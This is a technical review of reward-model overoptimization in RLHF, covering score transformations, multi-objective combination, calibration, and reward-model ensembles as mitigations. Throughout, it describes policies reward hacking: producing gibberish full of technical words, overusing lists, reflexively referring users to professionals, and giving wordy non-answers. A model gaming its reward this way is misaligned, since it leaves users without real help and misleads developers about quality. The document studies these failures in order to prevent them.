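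Their remedy adds a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch, which weakly anchors the overall level of the scores. Large positive and negative scores can cancel in the average, so the penalty does not directly prevent wide gaps between scores. It still reduced the spread of hidden-state lengths and kept their range similar on familiar and unfamiliar data.

Results with other losses also support this explanation. A loss that pushed chosen and rejected scores even further apart was consistently less accurate than plain Bradley-Terry, and a loss that stopped rewarding gaps beyond a fixed size sometimes did better on unfamiliar responses. But dividing the scores by their own magnitude did worse everywhere, so the size of a score seems to carry some useful information.

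Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with each kind of reward model. Without the penalty, the learned reward kept rising but the gold score stagnated in the second half of training. With the penalty, both kept rising. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard comparisons, where the better answer has the plainer style. It lowered accuracy on easy comparisons from 88.4% to 81.9%, so overall accuracy barely changed. The penalty may therefore have made the reward model rely less on style, which often points to the right answer in the easy cases.

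## Does turning scores into probabilities reduce overoptimization?

Hong and colleagues changed how the reward model learns. An easier remedy is to keep the reward model and transform its scores before the policy trains on them. Replacing log-odds with log win probabilities protected the policy at moderate values of beta in the example with response E. Some transformed scores have also helped a great deal with real reward models, but it is less clear that they helped because they were probabilities.

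### From a score to the chance of being good

Wang and colleagues call a response good if judges would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Their aim is a policy that produces what the reference policy would produce, given that the response is good. With beta equal to 1, the exponential tilt is that policy if the reward is log p(good | y). The Bradley-Terry model supplies that probability, so the reward should be

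log sigmoid(r(y) − r(reference response)).

Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centered transformation. Its curve is almost straight far below the reference and quickly flattens above it. One more unit of score adds 0.99 to the reward for a response 5 units below the reference, but only 0.004 for a response 5 units above it. The policy therefore gains much more from improving bad responses than good ones.

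For a verifier, log sigmoid(score) is already the log-probability of being correct, so it needs no centering. A model trained on comparisons does need centering, because its scores have an arbitrary offset. Adding 5 to every score in the running example, or subtracting 10, would leave all the win probabilities the same but change the log-sigmoid of the uncentered scores.

| Score of the reference answer | Reward gained from A to B | Reward gained from B to C |
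|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.00006 |
| −10 | 4.59 | 2.27 |

In the second row the policy has almost nothing to learn from, and in the third the gains are nearly the same as those from the raw log-odds. The offset can vary between prompts, so both problems can occur in one training run.

Developers do apply the sigmoid to uncentered scores. *BaseReward* (2025) trains a vision-language model on the sigmoid of a reward model's raw score. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested how well such values estimate the probability that an answer is correct. For one reward model with 8 billion parameters, the sigmoid of the raw score gave 0.90, while the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. Part of that error arises because the model had learned which answers people prefer rather than which are correct.

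The reference also determines where the reward starts to flatten. If it is too low, training stalls while responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of the 85th percentile of their scores, so a response counts as good if it scores above that predicted level.

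### Good on every count

The same definition gives a rule for combining goals. If the judgements on each property are independent for a given prompt and response, the chance that the response is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances. Its logarithm is a sum:

log p(good on all) = Σ log sigmoid(r_i(y) − r_i(reference response for property i)).

Adding the transformed rewards therefore amounts to a logical AND. In the earlier example, a response with a 90% chance on both helpfulness and harmlessness had the same summed log-odds as one with 45% and 99%, so training on the raw sums would leave their relative frequency unchanged. Training on the transformed sums with a beta of 1 multiplies the frequency of the balanced response relative to the other by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. With a beta of 0.1, the factor is nearly 400.

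The independence assumption applies to verdicts on a single response, so helpfulness and harmlessness may still conflict across responses. The assumption is necessary because separate reward models don't determine the probability that a response has both properties. If a response has a 50% chance of having each property, its chance of having both could be anything from 0 to 50%. The assumption fails badly when two reward models measure nearly the same thing. Adding their outputs then counts one verdict twice, which has the same effect as halving beta.

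A logical AND does not require every goal to improve. If a policy's chances of meeting two goals go from 90% and 50% to 80% and 90%, the product rises from 0.45 to 0.72 even though the policy gets worse on the first goal. Wang and colleagues adjust the references instead of using weights. Lowering the reference for one goal makes its reward flatten sooner, which shifts optimization toward the other goals.

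Some later systems combine scores by their geometric mean, whose logarithm is the average of the scores' logarithms. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules, does this to make the reward depend on meeting all the constraints at once. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of items, first rescales each goal's scores from 0 to 1 within a group of candidates. Taking the geometric mean of the rescaled scores prevents a high score on one goal from easily making up for a low score on another, but these scores are no longer probabilities. The paper notes that the method does not guarantee improvement on every objective. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) draws on economic theory for its transformations and also criticizes weighted sums for hiding how each goal is doing.

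### Raw and transformed scores at equal KL

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on public comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Each was a T5-base model with 220 million parameters. The team then used PPO to optimize PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, against either the raw or the transformed scores.

At the same beta, the transformed reward would leave the policy closer to its starting point than the raw reward would, because it gives little extra reward for high scores. The comparison is therefore between policies with similar KL divergences, chosen from many trained at different values of beta. For helpfulness, beta ran from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed ones.

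The evaluation used two judges. One was a larger T5-XXL reward model, and a response won if its score was above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was a PaLM 2 model prompted to compare each response with one from the starting model. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence with both judges.

The first measure somewhat favours the transformation, because optimizing the transformed helpfulness reward is close to optimizing for clearing the 85th percentile, while optimizing the raw reward favours a high average. However, the results were similar with other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 comparisons used no such threshold. The T5-XXL judge was also trained on the same preference dataset as the small reward models, so it may share some of their errors, which would make overoptimization look milder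 than it was.

At roughly equal KL divergence, the policies trained on transformed rewards produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. Wang and colleagues also counted two shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told the user to see a professional. The researchers found the second habit by sorting a heavily optimized policy's answers by topic, then counted it by searching for words such as "therapist" and "lawyer". The transformation substantially reduced both shortcuts. The counts don't show whether a given list or referral was useful, but the raw-score policies relied on them increasingly, which is consistent with reward hacking.

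When the two goals were combined, a response counted as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both in PPO and in best-of-N selection with up to 191 candidates. Transforming a single score can't change which response best-of-N selects, so the gain there must come from how the scores were combined. In PPO, the transformed sum was already better at low KL divergence, where there was little reward hacking, and its lead grew at high KL divergence. These results therefore support the logical AND separately from any effect on overoptimization.

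An ablation on helpfulness tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Centering alone changed nothing, as the offset ambiguity implies. The log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw score.

### The win probability itself as a reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward, trains the policy on

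sigmoid(r(y) − r(reference response)),

averaged over up to ten reference responses from the starting model. The average reward is then the reward model's estimate of how often the policy beats the starting model. This makes the win probability a utility, while the transformation of Wang and colleagues produces a posterior. The two rewards differ mainly on responses that rarely win. Raising a response's win probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.30 to the logarithm but only 0.009 to the probability.

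Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B for one epoch of PPO on about 33,000 examples, with a beta of 0.005. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared answers from before and after PPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and graded the post-PPO answers on a ten-point scale on MT-Bench.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score |
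|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.10% | 1.93 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.00% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.56% | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 66.98% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the centered score | 70.81% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the model's answers. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it produced meaningless text full of technical and celestial words. In a separate run on another dataset, the model was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, but it described the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

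The log-sigmoid reward ended slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval and slightly above it on MT-Bench. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, because the beta used here, 0.005, is about a quarter of the smallest value they used for helpfulness. A beta this small means conditioning on 200 independent approvals, each against a response at the 85th percentile. Even if a reward is the right log-probability, it can fail when the policy optimizes it this hard.

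Over a second epoch, the win rate declined under min-max scaling but stayed high under the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint, meaning the best version of the policy saved during training. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. In a smaller evaluation on a different dataset, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons and put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, against 68.5% from the judge GPT-5-nano. This suggests that the language-model judges were reasonable.

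### Is it only weaker optimization?

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range of scores. At any moment this change is linear, and it has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying beta by the range. If the scores ranged over 20 units, a beta of 0.005 would act like a beta of 0.1 on the raw score. Although the scaled score is not a probability, min-max scaling came within four points of the sigmoid.

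Dividing the score by its running standard deviation is also a linear change, but the policy trained that way collapsed. For normally distributed scores, the range of 33,000 samples is about eight standard deviations, so min-max scaling makes the KL penalty count about eight times as much as it does when scores are divided by the standard deviation. Fu and colleagues also rescale the policy's learning signals to a standard size in every batch, so the divisor mainly affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, and the critic, which is discussed below. In another experiment, they kept the raw score and raised beta, the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the learned reward fell while the win rate improved.

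The sigmoid also weakens optimization. A policy does better than the reference policy on the KL-regularized objective only if its gain in average reward exceeds beta times its KL divergence. Under the sigmoid, the starting model's average reward is 0.5, because it beats itself half the time, and the maximum is 1. The gain can't exceed 0.5, so at a beta of 0.005 the KL divergence of a policy that improves on the reference can't exceed 100. With raw scores, a gain of 10 units would allow a divergence of up to 2,000. Much of the difference between 0.10% and 70.81% may therefore come from the KL penalty restraining one policy much more than the other.

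This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues found an advantage at equal KL divergence. Distance from the reference policy is also not harmful in itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. A policy optimized on that model's scores had a win rate of 40.8% at a divergence of 114 without a KL penalty, compared with 36.0% at a divergence of 11.6 with the penalty.

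Policies trained toward the same theoretical optimum can still differ in true reward. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that doing this for k rounds has the same optimum as dividing beta by k. In experiments, the learned reward behaved as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than with the smaller beta. Transforming the scores could likewise help by changing the course of training, regardless of its effect on the optimum.

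### Bounds and the critic

Fu and colleagues explain their results with two design principles. The reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The bound is meant to help PPO's critic, a second network that predicts how much reward the policy will get. PPO reinforces a response according to how far its reward exceeds this prediction. Very large rewards make prediction harder, and the critic's errors then cause excessive policy updates. In their runs, the critic's loss was more stable with the sigmoid than with the raw score.

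The theorem gives this account little support. It shows that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, that limit is a million. The theorem also uses only the sigmoid's bounds, so it can't explain why one bounded reward works better than another.

Bounding the reward was not enough to prevent reward hacking in the experiments. One bounded function, a steep sigmoid shifted to the right, stays near zero until a response scores well above the reference, then rises abruptly to 1. Training with it was slow at first and led to reward hacking later. Uncentered versions of the sigmoid and of a similar function, the hyperbolic tangent, also did worse than centered ones. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the reference matters. A single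 reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

The centered hyperbolic tangent does not fit the probability explanation well. It equals 2 × sigmoid(2 × score difference) − 1, which is a rescaled and shifted win probability from a reward model with its log-odds doubled. If the original probabilities were correct, the doubled log-odds would give overconfident ones. The centered version still outperformed the uncentered one, so the benefit of centering does not depend on using the right probability.

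### A smaller effect without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces each response.

Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid mattered less with GRPO, which has no critic, than with PPO. With PPO, training on the raw score collapsed on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma2-9B, while training with the sigmoid stayed stable on both. With GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% during training on the raw score. It also fell with the sigmoid, but ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, GRPO led to no lasting reward hacking, and the raw score gave a slightly higher final win rate, 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take the contrast between PPO and GRPO as evidence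 that a steadier critic is an important part of the sigmoid's benefit.

GRPO also differs from PPO in normalizing rewards within each group of responses, which could explain the contrast. Suppose a group consists of four copies of response B and one of C. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between B and C from 2.31 in log-odds to 0.009 in win probability, but dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes this. C has an advantage of 2 and each B has −0.5 with either kind of reward. In groups where every response is already good, GRPO therefore cancels much of the flattening that was meant to prevent overoptimization.

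*SAW* (2026) describes a related problem with several rewards. When GRPO normalizes their sum, different combinations of rewards can get the same advantage. In a group of two, a response that is better on one goal gets the same advantage as one that is better on both. One proposed fix normalizes each reward separately before adding them. If the rewards are log-probabilities, this would give each goal a weight that depends on how much its scores vary in the group, and the sum would no longer be the log-probability of being good on every goal.

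In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) independently tested Preference as Reward, using it as a baseline for their own method. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO.

| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with Preference as Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogue, 4 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion parameters | 39.81 | 39.33 |
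| Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | 54.78 | 54.97 |

The mathematics rewards were 0 or 1. With only two reward values, GRPO's normalization produces the same advantages after any increasing transformation, so the small differences in those rows are probably noise. The dialogue results improved, but the test was weak because the reward model's average score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.08 during training, and the sigmoid is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, GRPO would have cancelled most of the transformation here too.

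### Ranks and better probabilities

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with the share of the reference policy's responses that it matches or beats. This share depends only on the order of the scores, not on their offset or scale. A response with an extremely high score therefore gets a reward of 1, the same as any other response that matches or beats all the reference responses.

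Matrenok and colleagues prove that when beta is small enough, applying another increasing function to this share does not change the best policy, provided the function is finite at 1. For example, at a beta of 0.01, a response at the 99th percentile gets 36.8% of the weight of an equally common top response if the reward is the share, and 36.6% if it is the share's logarithm. The logarithm still did slightly worse in preliminary experiments, which they attribute to how the optimization proceeds.

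With Llama 8B, the method that transforms reward scores reached length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates of 50.6% and 49.8% on two datasets. REBEL, which fits the policy to differences between raw scores, reached 46.3% and 39.5%. The two methods also use different loss functions, so the transformation may not explain the whole gap. Both were much less biased towards long answers than methods that first convert the scores to preferences, so reducing this bias does not require a transformation.

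Agnihotri and Kapoor came closer to testing whether accurate probabilities make better rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Both judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct and went through the same calibration procedure, but one judge's estimates were about twice as accurate on the policy's own answers. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the size of the reward could affect training.

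Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the more accurate judge and to 75.5% with the other. The 1.3-point difference between the judges has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so it could be due to chance. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Under both judges, the average reward stayed below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. Overoptimization didn't occur with either judge, so the experiment can't show whether better probabilities would reduce it.

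### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Fu and colleagues compared their transformations at a single beta. A more informative experiment would test each transformation over its own range of betas and plot true quality against KL divergence. It would include the centered raw score, the same score clipped to a fixed range, its sigmoid and its log-sigmoid. Min-max scaling with a fixed range would need no separate curve, because it would only move the policy along the raw score's curve.

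If the raw score's curve rose as high as the others, the transformations would just be convenient ways of setting beta. If clipping worked as well as the sigmoid, the benefit would come from bounding the score. To test whether it matters that the sigmoid's output represents a probability, researchers could make the sigmoid steeper or flatter, again tuning beta each time. If it does matter, the best version should be the one whose win probabilities match those of real judges.

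Repeating the comparison without a critic, and without dividing by the standard deviation, would show how much of the benefit comes from PPO. Researchers could also avoid training by reweighting a fixed pool of responses according to each tilt, as Aouad and colleagues did.

Wang and colleagues ran the experiments closest to this design, and the transformation did better than a simple change of beta. They did not test another bounded function, so we can't tell whether one would work as well as the log-probability. In the example with E, tuning beta raised the raw score's win rate to at most about 80%, while the log win probability reached 99%. This suggests that a similar gap should remain after tuning if a real reward model's worst errors also have extreme scores. If its errors are spread over ordinary scores, the sigmoid has little to flatten, and the curves should lie close together.

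## What does confidence in a reward score mean?

Turning scores into win probabilities helps only if the probabilities are accurate, and a score does not show how much to trust it. In the running example, response B scores 4.60 higher than response A. A developer could interpret that gap in four ways.

| What the gap might mean | A case that produces it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| B is much better | B corrects a dangerous dose in A | Judges' choices between gambles |
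| Nearly everyone prefers B | B corrects a spelling mistake in A | Verdicts from many different judges |
| The data support B firmly | B won 990 of 1,000 comparisons | The number of comparisons |
| B is far from the training data | No judge has rated text like B, and the network extrapolated | New verdicts on texts like B |

Several of these can hold at once, and the fitted scores can't be used to distinguish them, because the model outputs one score per response and the difference is 4.60 in every row. How strongly people prefer B is separate from how many of them prefer it, as the earlier comparison of win rates and utilities showed, and both are separate from the amount of evidence. If B won 99 of 100 comparisons, a rough 95% interval for the log-odds runs from 2.6 to 6.6. If it won 990 of 1,000, the gap is the same but the interval runs from 4.0 to 5.2. An even split of 1,000 comparisons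 gives a gap of 0 and an interval of −0.12 to 0.12, so a small gap can be estimated more precisely than a large one.

### Averaging scores and averaging probabilities

Developers often train several reward models and look at how far they disagree. Suppose two equally credible models give log-odds of +10 and −2 that response X beats response Y. There are at least three ways to combine these estimates.

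| Operation | Combined log-odds | Chance that X wins |
|---|---|---|
| Add the log-odds | 8 | 99.97% |
| Average the log-odds | 4 | 98% |
| Average the probabilities | 0.24 | 56% |

Adding the log-odds is right if the models summarize independent evidence and X and Y were equally likely to win before that evidence. Two models trained on the same comparisons don't summarize independent evidence, so adding would count the data twice. Averaging the log-odds makes sense if both models measure one true value with small, independent errors, but measurements 12 units apart can't both have small errors. If the models are rival hypotheses about the true reward and one of them is right, with each equally likely, the chance that X wins is the average of 99.995% and 11.9%, or 56%.

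Averaging the scores also gives the more extreme model more influence. If the first model's log-odds were +20, the averaged score would imply a probability of 99.99%, while the average of the probabilities would still be 56%. When the scores are utilities in common units, their average is the right quantity for choosing between responses, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, but it measures X's expected utility, not its probability of winning.

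*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, separates aleatoric uncertainty (randomness that more data would not remove) from epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). In the example, about four fifths of the variance in the outcome is epistemic, because it comes from the disagreement between the models. If both models had given 56%, the total variance would be the same, but all aleatoric.

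The difference matters to anyone who can investigate before choosing. A developer who always picks X wins 56% of the time. One who first finds out which model is right, then picks X or Y accordingly, wins 94% of the time. If both models had given 56%, finding out which was right would not raise the developer's win rate.

### How to measure calibration

If a model is calibrated, the responses it gives an 80% chance of winning a comparison win 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins, then average the absolute difference between each bin's mean prediction and its observed frequency, weighting bins by size. For pairs, *RewardUQ* counts every comparison in both orders, since "X beats Y" at 80% is the same forecast as "Y beats X" at 20%.

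A forecast can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of models that score steps of reasoning, notes that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always predicting the average success rate. Suppose half of all answers are correct. A judge that always outputs 50% has an ECE of 0. Another judge gives 80% to a group of answers of which 90% are correct, and 20% to an equally large group of which 10% are correct. Its ECE is 0.10, but it is far more useful because its scores separate mostly correct answers from mostly incorrect ones.

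The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), ranks the two judges sensibly, at 0.25 for the constant forecast and 0.10 for the informative one. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

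which is lowest at q = p. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train reward models, is also proper. Training therefore does aim at correct probabilities, but only for the kind of comparisons in the dataset.

Calibration is also an average over whatever cases the researcher pools. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecast that predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of situation. If the two are equally common and it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the forecast is calibrated overall but wrong in both. A reward model could likewise be calibrated overall while overrating every answer about medicine and underrating every answer about law.

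### How well calibrated are reward models?

Calibration varies widely on benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ECE of 26.7% on RewardBench for a baseline with 32 billion parameters. A reward model that outputs a distribution over quality ratings had an ECE of 10.6%, and a version with further training had 5.2%. Ranking accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9%.

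Most of the uncertainty-aware models in *RewardUQ* had an ECE below 10% on the same benchmark. The researchers had chosen training settings that kept ECE under 5% on validation data, so these results show what developers can achieve when they select for calibration. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 50%.

Thies and colleagues examined the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This link was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints, perhaps because one small mistake in these tasks makes an otherwise good answer wrong. However, the formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores. A Bradley-Terry model outputs the logarithm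 of a strength, so the formula should use exp(score) instead. If the researchers' code follows the printed formula, the measured errors are weak evidence of how well calibrated the models' implied probabilities are.

Calibration also depends on the hypothesis. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built one of the judges they tested, recalibrated every method with 100 labels. In predicting whether a single answer was correct, or met its instructions, the company's judge had a Brier score of 0.184 (lower is better), and a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs had 0.217. On RM-Bench, which tests preferences between responses, the reward model was clearly better, at 0.079 against 0.160.

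*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer wherever a system needs real confidence from a reward model, as a safety filter does. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a common type called Platt scaling, which replaces a log-odds value z with

a × z + b,

where a and b come from labelled examples. A value of a below 1 corrects overconfidence, and b adjusts the overall level. Such a layer preserves the order of the scores when a is positive, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

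It may also fail on new subjects. When a and b were fitted on mathematics, the company's judge became better calibrated in four other domains, but an ordinary judge, which used the same underlying model's next-token probabilities, became worse calibrated in all four. Even the company's judge was too confident about code, since the programs it gave more than a 90% chance of being correct were correct 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that a judge can't detect every hidden-test failure just by reading the code.

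### Calibration while the policy changes

Benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. In the mathematics runs described earlier, Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded whether each of 25,600 answers per run was correct. On these answers, the company's judge had an ECE of 0.074 and the ordinary judge had an ECE of 0.141, although both had been calibrated on other models' answers.

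In another run, the policy trained only on problems that it had mostly failed before. The company's judge was overconfident in that run, with an average estimate of 28% when only 17% of answers were correct. A change in the base rate could explain much of this, because 36% of answers in the calibration data were correct. If correct and incorrect answers each keep their usual distribution of scores, then by Bayes' rule every log-odds should fall by about 1.0 when the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 17%. An estimate of 50% would become 27%. The same explanation fits the earlier runs, where the judge's estimates were slightly too low on average, if the policy got more than 36% of those problems right. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

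Other errors may remain even with unlimited data from the original policy, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the best compromise for the responses in the dataset, but the responses that the policy writes later would need a different one. In the earlier example of a proxy that overrates length, a model that can only fit a straight line to short responses would still overrate length after training on a million more short responses.

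Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. Each pair's weight is the current policy's probability of writing both responses, divided by the original policy's. If the policy now writes one response three times as often and the other half as often, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. In a summarization task with a gold model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 62.9% with standard PPO and 73.6% with the new method after two retrainings.

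The weights may have contributed little. To keep them stable, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the KL penalty so that it held the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a separate test with one random seed, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Reweighting also needs relevant comparisons, and in the earlier example no judge had rated anything like response E.

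Reward models can fit the same data and still score new responses differently. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on the task and model size. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was small. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be accurate on the responses that optimization finds.

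### Should uncertainty raise a reward or lower it?

Hahami and colleagues ask which single score should replace an uncertain one in the KL-regularized objective. They derive two answers with opposite effects.

Their Bayesian answer extends Levine's model of success to uncertain scores. The probability of success is then proportional to the average of exp(r/beta), so the effective score is

beta × log E[exp(r/beta)].

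Suppose beta is 0.5 and a response is equally likely to score 1 or 3. Then exp(r/beta) is either 7.4 or 403, and the average, 205, is what a response known to score 2.66 would give. Averaging exp(r/beta) therefore favours the uncertain response over one known to score 2, for the same reason that conditioning on success favoured a gamble earlier. If the score follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the effective score is m + s²/(2 × beta). With m = 2, s = 1 and beta = 0.5, the effective score is 3.

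The robust answer imagines an adversary who can replace the distribution of scores with a worse one, at a price of beta times the KL divergence from the original. The lowest total of average score and price is

−beta × log E[exp(−r/beta)],

or m − s²/(2 × beta) in the normal case. In the example, the adversary moves the mean from 2 to 0, which costs 1, so the effective score is 1. Compared with an equally common response that certainly scores 2, the optimized policy produces the uncertain response 7.4 times as often under the Bayesian formula and 7.4 times less often under the robust one.

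The Bayesian version is not always too optimistic. If r is a log win probability and beta is 1, applying it to the two models that disagreed about X and Y gives an effective win probability of 56%. This is the ordinary average of their win probabilities, which is the correct value under the rival-hypothesis reading. Averaging the log-probabilities gives 35%, and the robust formula gives 21%.

Problems arise at a smaller beta. When beta is 0.1, the formula conditions on ten approvals in a row. X gets all ten about half the time, because under the first hypothesis it almost always wins approval. A response known to have a 90% chance of each approval gets all ten only 35% of the time. Conditioning on ten approvals therefore favours X, even though X is less likely to get a single approval (56% against 90%).

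The robust formula includes three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They are the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the formula approaches the average as beta grows and the lowest score as beta shrinks. The third rule equals the formula if the scores are normally distributed and the variance is multiplied by 1/(2 × beta). For other distributions, it is an approximation that leaves out the later terms of a series.

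Those terms can matter. For example, if eight of ten models give a response a score of 3 and two give it −2, the average is 2 and the variance is 4.

| Beta | Robust formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18 |

In the last row, the variance penalty produces a score far below the lowest that any of the models gave.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It uses the same beta for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, an acknowledged simplification. In the best-of-N experiments of Coste and colleagues, the best weight on the variance was 0.5. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked in their reinforcement-learning runs, the formula would set the variance weight at 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may compensate for poor calibration. They also note that a variance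 estimate from five models has a relative error of about 71%.

### What ensembles prevent

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design described earlier, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five much smaller models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the average score still led to overoptimization, but optimizing the lowest score or applying the variance penalty prevented it.

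In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their ensembles did better than single reward models, particularly when the members came from different pretraining runs, but some forms of reward hacking remained. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused certain answer formats. In one case, every member gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. When all the members make the same mistake, the variance is zero and the lowest score is as wrong as the average. If all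 five models gave response E a score of 20, none of the three rules would lower that score.

The offset ambiguity can also make an ensemble meaningless. If two models are identical except that one adds 5 to every score, the lower score always comes from the other. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small training penalty that pushes the sum of the scores for the two responses in each training pair towards zero.

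### Separate outputs for confidence

An ensemble takes a lot of compute, so some researchers build the uncertainty into one model. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, and a Bayesian final layer. The Bayesian layer tracks which differences between responses the training comparisons have covered. Suppose the prior contributes 1 unit of information about every feature and the comparisons add 99 units about one of them. A response with a value of 1 on that feature and 0 on all others has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1. If the 1 is instead on a feature that no comparison has tested, the uncertainty is 1. The method can still miss an unfamiliar response if the underlying language model represents it the same way as a familiar one.

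No method was consistently best. The choice and size of the underlying language model mattered more than the method, and methods that kept that model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The study did not train policies, so it can't show which estimates would best prevent overoptimization.

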